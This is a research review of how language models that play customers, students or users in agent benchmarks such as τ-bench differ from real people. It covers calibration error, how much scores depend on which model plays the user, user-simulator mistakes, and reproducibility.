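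The cause of this gap is unclear. The two groups sent messages of similar length and used polite phrases about equally often. But the agent took the right kind of action with a wrong detail, such as the wrong item, in 39.0% of conversations with AAVE speakers, compared with 25.2% for speakers of Standard American English. It may have misunderstood the dialect. The participants may also have interpreted the written instructions differently, or differed in ways that the statistical model did not include. Since all the AAVE speakers in the sample were Black and all the others White, the study can't separate the effect of dialect from the effects of other differences between those groups.

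The differences between countries were not statistically significant. The largest difference between the Standard American English speakers and another country's participants was 5.7 points, but with around 160 conversations per country, a difference would need to be about 11 points to be significant. The study rules out very large differences between countries but not moderate ones.

### A larger comparison

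*Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, by Zhou and colleagues, used all 165 tasks and 451 people. Three separate groups of participants each produced one conversation per task, and 31 models simulated the customer on the same tasks. The agent was always OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

Comparing the three groups of participants shows how much people differ from one another. The calibration error between groups was 8.1 points, which is a more realistic target for a simulator than zero. The median error among the 31 simulators was 12.3 points. Zhou and colleagues also based their difficulty levels on the average over all the simulators, so chance variation in any one simulator's runs matters less than in the smaller study.

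The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models playing the customer than with people. It succeeded less often with the four models trained specifically to imitate people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to those models' difficulty in following complex instructions.

To measure how closely a simulator resembles people, they combined six scores into a User-Sim Index:

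index = (communication style + information pattern + clarification + reaction to errors + outcome calibration + ratings) / 6

All six scores run from 0 to 100. Outcome calibration is 100 minus the calibration error in percentage points. The ratings score measures how closely the simulator's answers to a survey about the agent match people's answers. The other four scores compare behaviours such as politeness. The score for each behaviour is twice the smaller of the simulator's and people's figures, divided by their sum. For example, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3% of theirs, so the score is 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3) = 0.48, or 48 out of 100. A category's score is the average over its behaviours.

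| | People compared with other people | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 | 26.4 |
| Information pattern | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 | 71.2 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 | 50.8 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 | 48.9 |
| Outcome calibration | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 | 91.9 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 | 72.7 |
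| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 71.2 | 60.3 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 models, well below the 92.7 for people. Communication style accounts for much of the difference.

As a simulated user, Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved much less like a person than the other two models did, but the agent's success rates with it were as close to the rates with people as the rates for two groups of people were to each other. A simulator can therefore predict success rates without sounding like a customer. An evaluator who needs only success rates should look at outcome calibration rather than the whole index, of which it makes up one sixth. The whole index is more useful to someone who wants to read the conversations to find out why an agent fails, or to train an agent on them.

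More capable models were not reliably better simulators. Describing a character did not help either, as the index fell when Zhou and colleagues added a persona to the prompt. Seshadri and colleagues gave the simulated customer a first name and home city from a particular country, with mixed results. The calibration error fell by 7.9 points for Indian participants, rose by 8.6 for Kenyans and hardly changed for Nigerians. They sorted the tasks into new levels after each change, so chance may account for part of these shifts.

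### How simulated customers behave differently

In the data from Zhou and colleagues, 29.0% of messages from people playing customers had fewer than three words, compared with 1.0% of messages from GPT-4o in the same role. In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postal code, and for the order number if the customer had it, the person typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o gave the same details in full sentences and explained that it didn't remember the order number. The person needed eight turns, compared with three for GPT-4o.

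Simulated customers also tended to give more details early in the conversation, which saves the agent from asking for them. UserLM-8B, one of the models trained to imitate users, included 4.8 names, numbers or similar identifiers per message, compared with 2.6 for people.

When simulating users, GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of its messages, twice as often as people, even when the instruction was clear. In a task about exchanging a luggage set, the person briefly asked whether it was possible, while GPT-4o wrote about bad luck and crossed fingers. UserLM-8B expressed uncertainty less often than people, in only 3.0% of messages. An agent could get extra chances to offer help if a simulated user hesitates too much, and could avoid having to clarify a vague request if the user hesitates too little.

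People and GPT-4o, which played the simulated customer, also responded differently when the agent made a mistake. In an airline task, the agent looked up the wrong reservation, and the person replied only "Wrong reservation", twice. In the same task, the agent told GPT-4o that a booking did not match the trip it had described. GPT-4o apologised, asked for help and authorised the agent to add three bags to that booking anyway. Across all tasks, GPT-4o changed its request or approach in 19.1% of messages, compared with 8.4% for people. People were more likely to accuse the agent of doing something wrong. A simulated customer that adapts to the agent's mistakes may hide them, although here it could also have led the agent to change the wrong booking.

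These figures are approximate because they come from lists of words and text patterns. For example, a message containing "instead" can count as a change of approach even if it only asks for one product instead of another, as many of the tasks require. The difference in politeness is robust, though, because Seshadri and colleagues found it independently. In their study, 39.2% of the simulated customer's messages contained polite phrases, compared with 19.9% of people's, and simulated customers also asked questions about twice as often. The number of turns and the average message length differed little, so GPT-4o can lack very short replies and still have a fairly normal average length.

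### Ratings and the automatic score

After each conversation, participants in the larger study answered eight questions about the agent, and Zhou and colleagues had models answer them too. They looked most closely at OpenAI's GPT-5.1, whose agreement with people was typical of the models. Its ratings averaged 1.11 points higher than people's on a three-point scale for how human the agent seemed, and 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale for willingness to use the agent again. A developer relying on these ratings would think that customers liked the agent much more than they did. But GPT-5.1 was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

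People's judgments also disagreed with τ-bench's automatic score. Participants considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench marked as failures, and they reported failure or only partial success in 33% of the conversations it marked as passes. The association between the two verdicts was only 0.17, where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the automatic score misses most of what users care about.

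Participants and the program disagree partly because they have different information. A participant sees the agent's messages but not the database. If the agent says it ordered the right lamp but actually ordered another model, the participant may report success, while the program will correctly report failure. Participants don't see the company's policy either, so they can't tell whether the agent applied it correctly when it refused a request. The program passed 81% of the conversations in which participants reported that the agent had refused a request and clearly explained why, which suggests that most of these refusals were correct.

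The program can also be wrong. According to Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page on a public leaderboard for AI agents, 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known problems, such as incorrect answer keys, ambiguous descriptions and contradictions with the policy. An agent can therefore do everything right and still fail. These errors affect tests with human and simulated customers alike, so they need not create a gap between the two, but they make the absolute success rates less meaningful.

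User ratings and the automatic score therefore measure different things, and neither can replace the other. A customer may not notice a wrong refund that the program detects, but can report that the agent was tiresome or robotic.

### What role-playing participants can stand for

The two studies differ in size and design, but both leave the same question open about the people in them.

| | Seshadri and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
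|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 18 shop tasks | 115 shop and 50 airline tasks |
| People | About 340 in four countries | 451 in the United States |
| Agent | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
| Success with people | 45.2% (US participants) | 63.6% |
| Success with simulated customers | 50%, by construction | Up to 77.8% |
| Calibration error of simulated customers | 15.1 points (US participants) | 12.3 points for the middle simulator |
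| Calibration error between groups of people | Not measured | 8.1 points |

None of the participants were real customers. They had no money at stake, and they got their goals from a written instruction. A customer who has bought the wrong keyboard knows what is wrong with it, but a participant has to remember that the replacement should have clicky switches, a backlight and a full-size layout. If the participant forgets one of these, the final database will be wrong and the agent will fail.

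Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers, matched for difficulty. They blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulated customers. They blamed the agent, alone or together with the customer, for 35.6% and 51.1%, respectively. If these shares held for all the conversations with US participants, the agent would be at least partly to blame for a failure in about 20% of conversations with people and 26% of those with simulated customers, so it would look slightly better with people.

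The sample is too small to settle the matter, and assigning blame involves judgment. Yao and colleagues describe a τ-bench conversation in which the agent recommended the wrong lamp and the simulated customer accepted it without checking. They counted this as the agent's mistake, but another reader could blame both. Such differences in judgment may help explain why Yao and colleagues rarely blamed simulated customers, while Seshadri and colleagues blamed them for 40.0% of failures.

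The meaning of the gap in success rates depends on why participants fail. If they misread an instruction card, the human success rate underestimates the rate for real customers. But if they are vague or give incomplete answers, as real customers also do, the human rate is informative and the simulated one is too high. Seshadri and colleagues mention ambiguity, misunderstanding and partial compliance together, and their figures do not separate these causes.

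Zhou and colleagues filtered out careless participants by having GPT-5 score each conversation on how well the participant had played the role and answered the survey. They kept only conversations that scored at least 80 out of 100. In a check on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected six of the 40 that one of the researchers had approved. The filter probably removed people who had ignored the task, but it may also have removed some who were confused or uncooperative in a realistic way. If so, the agents' 63.6% success rate with human participants would be too high, and the gap with simulated customers too small.

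Role-playing participants are probably good evidence of how people type to an agent, including how short their messages are, how much information they volunteer and how they respond to a confusing question. They are weaker evidence of how often real customers get what they want. They can't show how customers behave when they are truly angry about a lost refund, or when they give up and phone the company instead. A company with its own customer conversations could check this by comparing the outcomes of real requests with those of simulated versions of the same requests.

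In each study, people talked to only one agent, so neither study can show whether simulated customers help some agents more than others, which could change the agents' ranking on a benchmark. An agent that is bad at asking questions, for instance, would benefit most from customers who volunteer everything. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of their simulation with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, and the ranking of the five simulators they tried stayed largely the same. But they did not collect new human conversations with it, so it remains unknown whether the two agents would rank in the same order with people as with simulated customers.

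### Beyond customer service

Customer service is well suited to simulation because everything a τ-bench customer needs to know fits into a paragraph, and each request has one correct outcome. According to systems-analysis.ru's encyclopedia entry *Τ bench*, a 2025 successor added telecom tasks in which the customer can also operate tools. Neither human study covers these tasks.

In programming, the gap in success rates between simulated and real users could be larger or smaller than in τ-bench. It could be larger because users react to code that the agent has just written, and may notice only after running it that their original request was wrong, which is harder to simulate than a request to a shop. It could be smaller if the technical work is the hardest part of a task, because an overly helpful simulated user may then raise the success rate less than it does in a shop, where getting information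 from the customer is much of the job.

Patients may not know which symptoms are important, and may leave out something embarrassing. Whoever writes a list of symptoms for a simulated patient has already done some of the doctor's work by deciding what belongs on it. Seshadri and colleagues expect that differences in personal style and culture could matter more in healthcare, where conversations are longer, but they did not test this.

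Some evidence comes from teaching, where researchers use simulated students to train and test AI tutors. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) compared several ways of simulating students against real mathematics tutoring sessions. Models that were only prompted to act as students performed poorly, and models trained for the role did much better but were still limited. A student's mistakes are harder to imitate than a customer's request because the model has to make the kinds of mistakes a learner would make.

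## How much does the result depend on which model plays the person?

Comparing a simulated user with people is expensive, but an evaluator can inexpensively compare it with another simulated user by keeping the agent and the tasks the same and changing only the model that plays the person. If the score changes, it partly measures that model.

### Seven feedback models for one system

In 2023, Wang and colleagues used MINT to test GPT-3.5 with comments from each of seven models, including GPT-4. They also measured how well each of the seven solved the tasks itself. Both columns of the table are in percentage points.

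| Model writing the comments | Its own success rate, compared with GPT-3.5's | Change in GPT-3.5's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +33.3 | +15.2 |
| Code Llama 34B, instruct | −19.1 | +3.2 |
| Code Llama 34B, base | −8.0 | +2.4 |
| Claude Instant 1 | +9.7 | +1.5 |
| Llama 2 70B, base | −9.7 | −0.5 |
| GPT-3.5, long-context version | +4.1 | −10.4 |
| Llama 2 70B, chat | −18.3 | −14.0 |

GPT-3.5 completed 36.2% of the tasks without comments and between 22.2% and 51.4% with them, depending on which model wrote the comments. On 586 tasks, a change of less than 5 or 6 percentage points could be due to chance, so comments from four of the seven models had no clear effect. Comments from GPT-4 clearly raised the completion rate, while those from the chat version of Llama 2 and the long-context version of GPT-3.5 clearly lowered it.

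The instruct version of Code Llama was the weakest of the seven models at solving tasks, but its feedback raised GPT-3.5's score more than that of any other model except GPT-4. Wang and colleagues conclude that the ability to give feedback may be independent of the ability to solve tasks. Across all seven models, the correlation between the two is 0.61, but it falls to 0.07 without GPT-4, which is far ahead in both. A very strong model may still be a good choice, but a modest lead in solving tasks is no reason to expect better feedback.

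Wang and colleagues do not explain why some comments did harm. Perhaps a poor reviewer praises a wrong answer, and the tested model then wastes one of its two proposals on it.

### Smaller differences between simulated users

Scores have changed much less when evaluators changed the model playing a customer or user. *Lost in Simulation* tested GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 shop tasks of τ-bench, with four different models as the customer. Averaged over three runs, the agent completed 67.0% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Variation between runs would not readily explain these differences. The paper concludes that user simulation is not robust.

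Two later benchmarks led to the opposite conclusion. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) has 516 tasks in simulated versions of apps such as Amazon and Spotify. The agent has to consult the user when a request is ambiguous or impossible, or when an action needs approval. *BizAgentBench* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) has 50 long tasks based on the procedures of a payments company, with a simulated customer who supplies private information and approves transactions.

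| | Agent | Models that played the user | Lowest and highest success rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Lost in Simulation* | GPT-4o | 4, from three companies | 67.0% and 75.9% | 8.9 points |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 3, all from OpenAI | 39.2% and 44.5% | 5.3 points |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3.8-27B | 4 | 30.7% and 36.0% | 5.3 points |

The two studies differ more in their conclusions than in their numbers. Chen and colleagues call the simulated user stable because the standard deviation across their three models is only 2.2 points. The same calculation gives 3.5 points for the four models in *Lost in Simulation*. As a share of the average success rate, the range is about 13% in both studies. The three models from OpenAI may also resemble each other more than models from different companies do.

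The two smaller ranges are also imprecise. If Chen and colleagues ran the 516 tasks once with each user model, the margin of error for a difference between two models is about 6 points. For BizAgentBench, with 150 runs per simulated user, it could be as much as 11 points. Both results are consistent with the choice of user model having no effect, and also with a difference as large as the one in *Lost in Simulation*.

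Even the 8.9-point range is far below the 29 points in MINT, probably partly because Wang and colleagues included some weak models, while the later studies compared mostly strong ones. The jobs also differ, since a teacher in MINT has to find the error and decide what to say about it, whereas a simulated customer receives the facts in advance.

Chen and colleagues restrict the simulated user further. They remove specific information from each task and store it as question-and-answer pairs. When the agent asks a question, the simulated user decides whether it matches one of the pairs. If it does, the simulated user puts the stored answer into natural language. If not, it deflects, for example by telling the agent to decide for itself. The researchers read 312 replies and judged four to be wrong.

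The score depends heavily on whether the agent gets the simulated user's stored answers, and perhaps much less on which model words them. GPT-5.5 completed 41.8% of the tasks when it had to ask for the answers, 78.1% when it received them all at the start, and 12.8% when the simulated user refused to provide any. In BizAgentBench, telling the agent DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash everything the customer knew raised its success rate from 43.3% to 70.0%.

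This would explain why a tightly controlled user is easier to replace than a free one, but none of these studies tested it directly. A test would need to run the same user models under loose and strict instructions on the same tasks. Strict control also narrows what the evaluation tests, because a user limited to prepared answers cannot misremember an order or raise an unexpected concern.

*Lost in Simulation* notes that its result could also come from training data. Sonnet 4.5 is much newer than τ-bench and may have been trained on the benchmark's tasks. If so, it could steer the agent towards the expected solution when it plays the customer. The study could not separate this effect from that of using a more capable model.

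### When the simulated user makes a mistake

Two user models can produce the same average score but ruin different conversations. Evaluators find these cases by reading transcripts and comparing each of the simulated user's turns with its instructions. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the successor to τ-bench, divides the simulated user's mistakes into benign errors, which do not prevent the agent from completing the task, and critical errors, which can make even a correct agent fail.

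In one critical case, the agent asked a shop customer for final confirmation before changing an order. The simulated customer confirmed and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent could not make the change. In an airline task, the simulated customer was supposed to ask for a human agent if the outbound flight was unavailable, but instead told the agent to keep looking for flights.

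Two annotators reviewed each conversation, with GPT-4.1 as both agent and user.

| Domain | Conversations | With a benign error | With a critical error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 34 (34%) | 13 (13%) | 47 (47%) |
| Shop | 50 | 14 (28%) | 6 (12%) | 20 (40%) |
| Telecom | 50 | 5 (10%) | 3 (6%) | 8 (16%) |

A caption in the paper states that there were no critical errors in telecom, but the counts and the main text both give three.

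In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer has a simulated phone. If the agent asks whether airplane mode is on, the customer checks the phone and reports the result, so the customer has less to invent or forget. Barres and colleagues credit this design for the lower error rate. Total errors fell from 40% in the shop to 16% in telecom, a drop that is unlikely to be chance. Critical errors fell only from six conversations to three, which could easily be chance.

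In all the remaining telecom errors, the customer left the conversation before the agent had transferred it to a human, which a simulated phone cannot prevent. Of the 47 errors in the airline tasks, 11 were forgotten requirements and 15 were invented or misstated details. A phone display can prevent mistakes of both kinds.

These counts suggest a larger problem than the first audit of τ-bench did, in which Yao and colleagues attributed only 2% of failed airline conversations to the basic simulator. GPT-4.1 failed about 44% of the airline tasks in τ²-bench, so if the 13% of conversations with critical errors all ended in failure, they would account for about 30% of the failures. The two audits used different models to play the user, but they also used different methods. Yao and colleagues looked for the cause of each failure, while the later annotators checked every user turn against the instructions.

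In *τ-Knowledge*, Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) found a lower rate in a banking version of the benchmark. Two annotators with customer-service expertise found critical errors in only 4 of 194 conversations, or 2.1%. GPT-5.2 played the customer, following conditional rules written for each task and improvising only where no rule applied. For example, if the agent freezes all three of the customer's debit cards, the customer reveals that one has turned up in a jacket pocket. The study does not show how much of the low rate is due to these rules and how much to the newer model.

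### A model as the auditor

*J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese version of the τ-bench family, has much higher user error rates. GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed conversations between three candidate user models and three agents, and found at least one user error in 54% to 84% of runs, depending on the pair, and critical errors in 18% to 52%. The best candidate was GLM-5.2, with critical errors in 18% to 24% of runs. The worst on average was an older Qwen model that plays the user on existing public leaderboards.

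These rates are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because a model did the reviewing and a critical error here means one that affects the evaluation result. They also fit poorly with other results in the same paper. With GLM-5.2 as both agent and user, GPT-5.6 Sol found critical errors in 23.9% of runs, but on the finished benchmark GLM-5.2 failed only 85 of 834 runs, or 10.2%. Unless the two sets of runs were very different, more than half of the runs with a critical error must have ended in success. Either the user's mistakes sometimes made the task easier, or GPT-5.6 Sol labeled some errors critical that did not affect the result.

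Yano and colleagues also used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify failed runs by cause. It attributed 36 of GLM-5.2's 63 failures on the shop tasks to the simulated user, 23 to the agent and 4 to the benchmark. Simulator errors become more important as agents improve. If they make one conversation in ten impossible to complete, they have little effect on the ranking of agents that succeed 30% and 50% of the time. They matter much more for agents that succeed about 85% of the time, because the simulator can cause more of those agents' failures than the agents do.

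Most of the failures blamed on the simulated user occurred because it ended the conversation too early, although its general guideline specified when to stop. Yano and colleagues had translated this guideline into Japanese. They then repeated the shop tasks with the same user model, giving it an English version of the guideline and an instruction to speak Japanese. The table shows results over 342 runs per agent.

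| Agent | Success, Japanese guideline | Success, English guideline | Failures blamed on the user, Japanese → English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 85.1% | 87.4% | 16 → 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 81.6% | 89.2% | 36 → 12 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75.7% | 75.4% | 15 → 8 |
| gemma-4-31b | 72.8% | 79.2% | 37 → 19 |
| llm-jp-4.1-33b | 68.4% | 76.0% | 21 → 10 |

Changing only the instructions given to the user model raised success by 7.6 points for two agents, almost as much as the largest difference between user models in *Lost in Simulation*. An evaluator who names the user model but doesn't report its full prompt therefore omits something that may matter as much as the choice of model.

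The effect also differed between agents. GLM-5.2 moved ahead of Qwen3.5, and gpt-oss-120b fell from third place to last. This looks like a rater-by-system interaction, since the Japanese guideline lowered some agents' scores more than others' even though they all had the same simulated user. Several of the gaps are small enough that chance could have changed the order, so the evidence for different rankings is weaker than the evidence for better scores overall.

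Zhao and colleagues also found mistakes that they could address by changing the prompt. With their original instructions, the simulated customer broke the rules of the interaction on 4 of 50 tasks, for example by approving several requests at once. After they specified the order of actions more clearly, they found no violations, though with only 50 tasks the true rate could still be as high as about 6%.

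In *When Benchmarks Talk*, Pan, Shar and colleagues (2025) removed key information from coding problems so that the ten tested models had to get it from a simulated user. The models were fairly robust to errors in the feedback, but their ranking often changed between the original and interactive problems. Some models may be better at using feedback, or the simulated user may have suited some models better than others. Repeating the test with a second user model would help distinguish these explanations.

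### Small error bars from one user model

Evaluators often repeat a test three times with the same simulated user and report the variation between runs. This leaves out the variation that would come from choosing another user model. The results in *Lost in Simulation* are detailed enough for a rough estimate of both, expressed as variances in squared percentage points:

variance of one run's score = variance between user models + variance between runs ≈ 14 + 7

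About two thirds of the variance comes from the choice of user model. Averaging three runs with the same user model reduces the variance between runs from 7 to a little over 2. The variance between user models stays at 14, a standard deviation of nearly 4 points, however often the evaluator repeats the test. That estimate could be far off because it is based on only four user models. Still, an evaluator who can do several runs would probably learn more by spreading them over several user models than by repeating them all with one.

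Repeating an evaluation with other user models would often be affordable. Barres and colleagues report that one pass through all 279 tasks in τ²-bench cost about $40 with GPT-4.1 in both roles. At that price, three more passes with other user models would cost about $120, or somewhat more if those models are expensive.

*Lost in Simulation* also reports that results varied least when GPT-4o played both the agent and the customer, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points over three runs, compared with 3.3 points when Sonnet 3.7 played the customer. The paper suggests that similar models may produce more stable evaluations. Three runs are too few to establish this, because a difference at least this large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. Even if the effect is real, it would not mean that GPT-4o is a more realistic customer. Two copies of a model may interpret each other's messages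 unusually accurately, which would make results both stable and too high.

A single model can be unrealistically consistent when it plays a person. AlpacaFarm, a system that Dubois, Li and colleagues introduced in 2023, simulates the people who compare pairs of answers so that developers can train a model on their preferences. A single GPT-4 annotator gave more consistent judgments than people do, so the researchers used a pool of annotators based on different models and prompts, and reversed 25% of the judgments at random.

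The added variation changed the outcome of training. When developers train a model too hard to please its raters, its answers can get worse by human standards even as its scores keep rising. This happened with human feedback and with the noisy pool but not with GPT-4 alone, so a developer who relied only on GPT-4 would have missed the problem.

Random reversals imitate human disagreement only crudely, because they can reproduce how much people disagree without reproducing why. A perfectly consistent judge with 25% of its judgments reversed at random would agree with itself on a second pass 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). Its disagreements would be spread evenly over all the answers, and averaging enough judgments would remove them. People may disagree mostly about certain kinds of answers, and for lasting reasons, such as a preference for brevity.

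*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), a study of locally run model judges, treats a judge's agreement with itself and its agreement with people as separate measurements. Measuring self-agreement takes only a second run, so researchers may be tempted to report it alone.

### Retired models and missing records

Most of the simulated users described here run on the servers of a company that decides how long to offer each version. Seshadri and colleagues considered using Claude Sonnet 3.5 for their study of τ-bench, as the original τ-bench paper had, but it was retired in October 2025. They used GPT-4o instead. Its May 2024 version predates the benchmark by a month, so it cannot have learned the benchmark's tasks in training.

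Only models that existed before a benchmark are certain not to have seen it, and providers retire these first. Their replacements are more likely to have seen the tasks, so a researcher who repeats an old evaluation with a current model playing the customer can't tell whether a new score comes from the agent, from a different style of customer or from answers the customer model saw in training.

Some researchers record the exact version of the model, so others at least know which one they would need. Wang and colleagues report that their feedback came from the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and Barres and colleagues give the release date of each model they used. This protects against unannounced updates as long as the company still offers that version.

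Yano and colleagues considered only open-weight models for the simulated user. Anyone can download these models, and a company cannot withdraw copies that people have already saved. The candidates all run on eight Nvidia H100 chips, which are expensive but within reach of many institutions. However, the researchers suggest revisiting the choice as models improve, and a better simulated user would make new scores hard to compare with old ones. They could address this by running a few of the same agents with both the old and new users for a time.

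To repeat a run, other researchers need the model's name and version, the full prompt (including its language), the rules for ending a conversation, and the sampling settings, which control how much randomness goes into each reply. Runs can still differ when the randomness is set to zero. Barres and colleagues used that setting for both the agent and the simulated person and ran each task four times, and agents still succeeded on some attempts at a task and failed on others.

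Evaluators should also state how they handle broken runs. The τ-bench software that Yano and colleagues examined treated an empty reply from the agent as a technical fault. It tried again up to three times and then left the run out of the average. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, ended half of its 150 airline runs with an empty reply and still received a score of 93.3%. Yano and colleagues count such replies as failures and discard a run only if the simulated user produced the fault. Under this rule, the model scored 28.7% in a new set of runs. The 64.6-point drop was far larger than the effect of any change of simulated user.

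## How can a simulated user be tested and improved?

Annotators can find a simulated user's critical errors by reading transcripts, as they did for τ²-Bench, but this is slow. Several research groups have therefore built automatic measures of simulator quality. In November 2026, Zhou and colleagues tested those measures in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* by damaging simulated users on purpose and checking whether the damaged versions received lower scores.

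### Damaging a simulator on purpose

The study starts from real sessions in which people worked with an agent to produce something, such as a web app, a game or a logo. For each session, Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes a profile of the user's goal, requirements, writing style and reasons to stop. GPT-5.6 Terra then plays this user with a new agent. It starts with the person's first message and files, can inspect the agent's files as well as the conversation, and writes at most 30 messages. This is the control replay. A perturbed replay uses the same session and agent but changes one part of the simulator's setup.

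A good measure should usually score the control higher. The paired win rate shows how often it does:

paired win rate = (pairs in which the control scores higher + half the ties) / all pairs

Suppose a measure scores five pairs, and the control wins three, ties one and loses one. The win rate is (3 + 0.5) / 5 = 0.70. A rate of 0.5 means the measure doesn't distinguish the control from the damaged user, and a lower rate means the damaged user wins more often.

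Zhou and colleagues adapted three earlier suites, which are sets of measures meant to be used together. SimulatorArena compares simulated users with people in mathematics tutoring and document writing, VISTA checks whether a simulated user sticks to its description, and SWE-Together checks whether a simulated programmer raises the same points as the original one. The researchers count a kind of damage as detected by a suite if at least one of its measures gives the damaged replays a lower average score and the whole 95% confidence interval for the drop is above zero. The table shows which suites detected each kind of damage.

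| What the damaged user does | SimulatorArena | VISTA | SWE-Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours one agent and excuses its errors | no | no | no |
| Stays dissatisfied however good the work is | yes | yes | yes |
| Approves broken work | yes | no | no |
| Stops after about half the original number of messages | no | no | yes |
| States all requirements in the first two messages | yes | yes | yes |
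| Pursues a different goal | no | yes | no |
| Loses its list of requirements | no | no | yes |
| Writes in a contrasting style | yes | no | yes |
| Debugs the agent's code | yes | yes | yes |
| Switches to another language | yes | yes | no |
| Total detected | 6 | 5 | 6 |

The suites miss different kinds of damage, so an evaluator who used all three would have caught nine of the ten kinds and missed only favouritism.

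Favouritism is hard to see because a lenient customer can look natural in each conversation. The problem appears only when the same customer is strict with other agents. Favouritism is also the most harmful problem for a comparison of agents, because it is a rater-by-system interaction and can change their ranking.

Zhou and colleagues' suite detected all ten kinds of damage. It detected favouritism by ranking the agents by the simulated users' reactions and comparing the result with a reference ranking. The comparison uses Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs of agents that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Favouritism lowered τ by 0.04, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.08. SimulatorArena's ratings produced a drop of 0.03, but the interval reached zero, so this counted as a miss. Favouritism was the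 only kind of damage that the new suite detected and all three older suites missed, so its advantage over the three combined depends on a very small difference.

When the simulated user was damaged so that it approved broken work, the combined scores of the three older suites ranked the undamaged version higher in only 29% to 37% of pairs. The damaged version probably scored well because a user who accepts everything stays polite and on topic.

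The new suite made a similar mistake when the simulated user was made to stop early. One of its measures compares the mix of things simulated users do, such as reporting bugs or adding tasks, with the mix for real users. In all 200 random samples, this measure scored the simulator that stopped early as closer to real users than the original. The original simulator wrote more messages than real people do, so cutting its sessions short made them look more human.

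### What ten out of ten leaves open

Zhou and colleagues chose the damage and designed the suite that detected it. They sorted the ten kinds of damage under the same three headings as their measures, and took some of them from failures they had seen in their replays. The older suites were not designed for this material. The result shows that the new suite covers the failures its designers had in mind. A stronger test would have another group invent new kinds of damage after the suite was finished.

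The detection rule also favours suites with many measures, because each measure has a 2.5% chance of a false detection when the damage has no effect. If the new suite's eight main measures were independent, at least one would give a false detection about 18% of the time (1 − 0.975⁸), compared with 7% for VISTA's three measures.

It is also unclear how much damage there was to find. Human raters who compared the two replays picked out the damaged one only 56% of the time, counting "unsure" as half right. They reached only 68% even when the damage was a switch to another language, which suggests that they didn't know what to look for. In other cases the damage may not have been visible, because a simulated user told to excuse errors behaves normally if the agent makes none.

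Detecting an average difference is also easier than sorting individual sessions. Zhou and colleagues set a filter to pass only 5% of the replays with damaged goals, requirements, style, role or language. At that setting, their best measure kept 68% of real users' sessions but only 10% of undamaged simulated sessions, so it distinguished real users from simulators much better than it distinguished sound simulators from broken ones.

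One published example shows why the right verdict can be debatable. A real user asked for help starting a YouTube channel, rejected the agent's first suggestion, and chose alternate history as the topic. In the replay, the simulated user also rejected the first suggestion but chose internet mysteries. VISTA and SWE-Together gave the simulated user full marks for keeping to the goal, while the new suite reported a major departure. But the real user seems to have picked the topic from the original agent's suggestions, and a different agent will suggest different topics. A person in the simulated user's position might also have chosen something else.

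### No simulator leads at every level

Zhou and colleagues then applied their suite to six simulators, using 351 real sessions in 23 languages. Ranking agreement measures whether simulated users rank nine agents in the same order as real users do. The population score compares simulated and real users on overall patterns, such as message length and reactions to errors. The session score measures whether each simulated user keeps the goal, requirements and manner of the person it represents. All three scores run from 0 to 100, and the overall score is their geometric mean, the cube root of their product.

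| Simulator | Ranking agreement | Population | Individual sessions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New profiles, Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 | 70 |
| SimulatorArena, GPT-5 mini | 57 | 79 | 74 | 69 |
| New profiles, GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 | 64 |
| New profiles, Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 | 61 |
| τ²-Bench, GPT-4.1 | 33 | 82 | 74 | 59 |
| MIMESIS-9B, trained to imitate users | 27 | 82 | 61 | 51 |

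The top two simulators score almost the same overall but suit different purposes. Of the 36 possible pairs of the nine agents, SimulatorArena's simulator ranked 30 in the same order as the reference (τ = 0.67). The simulator based on Sonnet 5 did so for 26 (τ = 0.44), although it behaved more like real users. The four-pair difference could be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that the most lifelike simulator is best for comparing agents.

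Simulated users can rank agents in the wrong order because they fail to notice differences in quality. In one case, a simulated user asked two agents for a channel name, a description, a logo and a banner. It called both packages "perfect", although one agent delivered the image files and the other delivered only text prompts for making the images in another program.

The profiles can also carry over the first agent's choices. In a session about a voice assistant, the user asked for speech software that runs on an ordinary processor, and the agent picked two programs. The profile then listed both as requirements. A new agent that chose equally good alternatives could displease the simulated user, even though the real user would see no reason to object.

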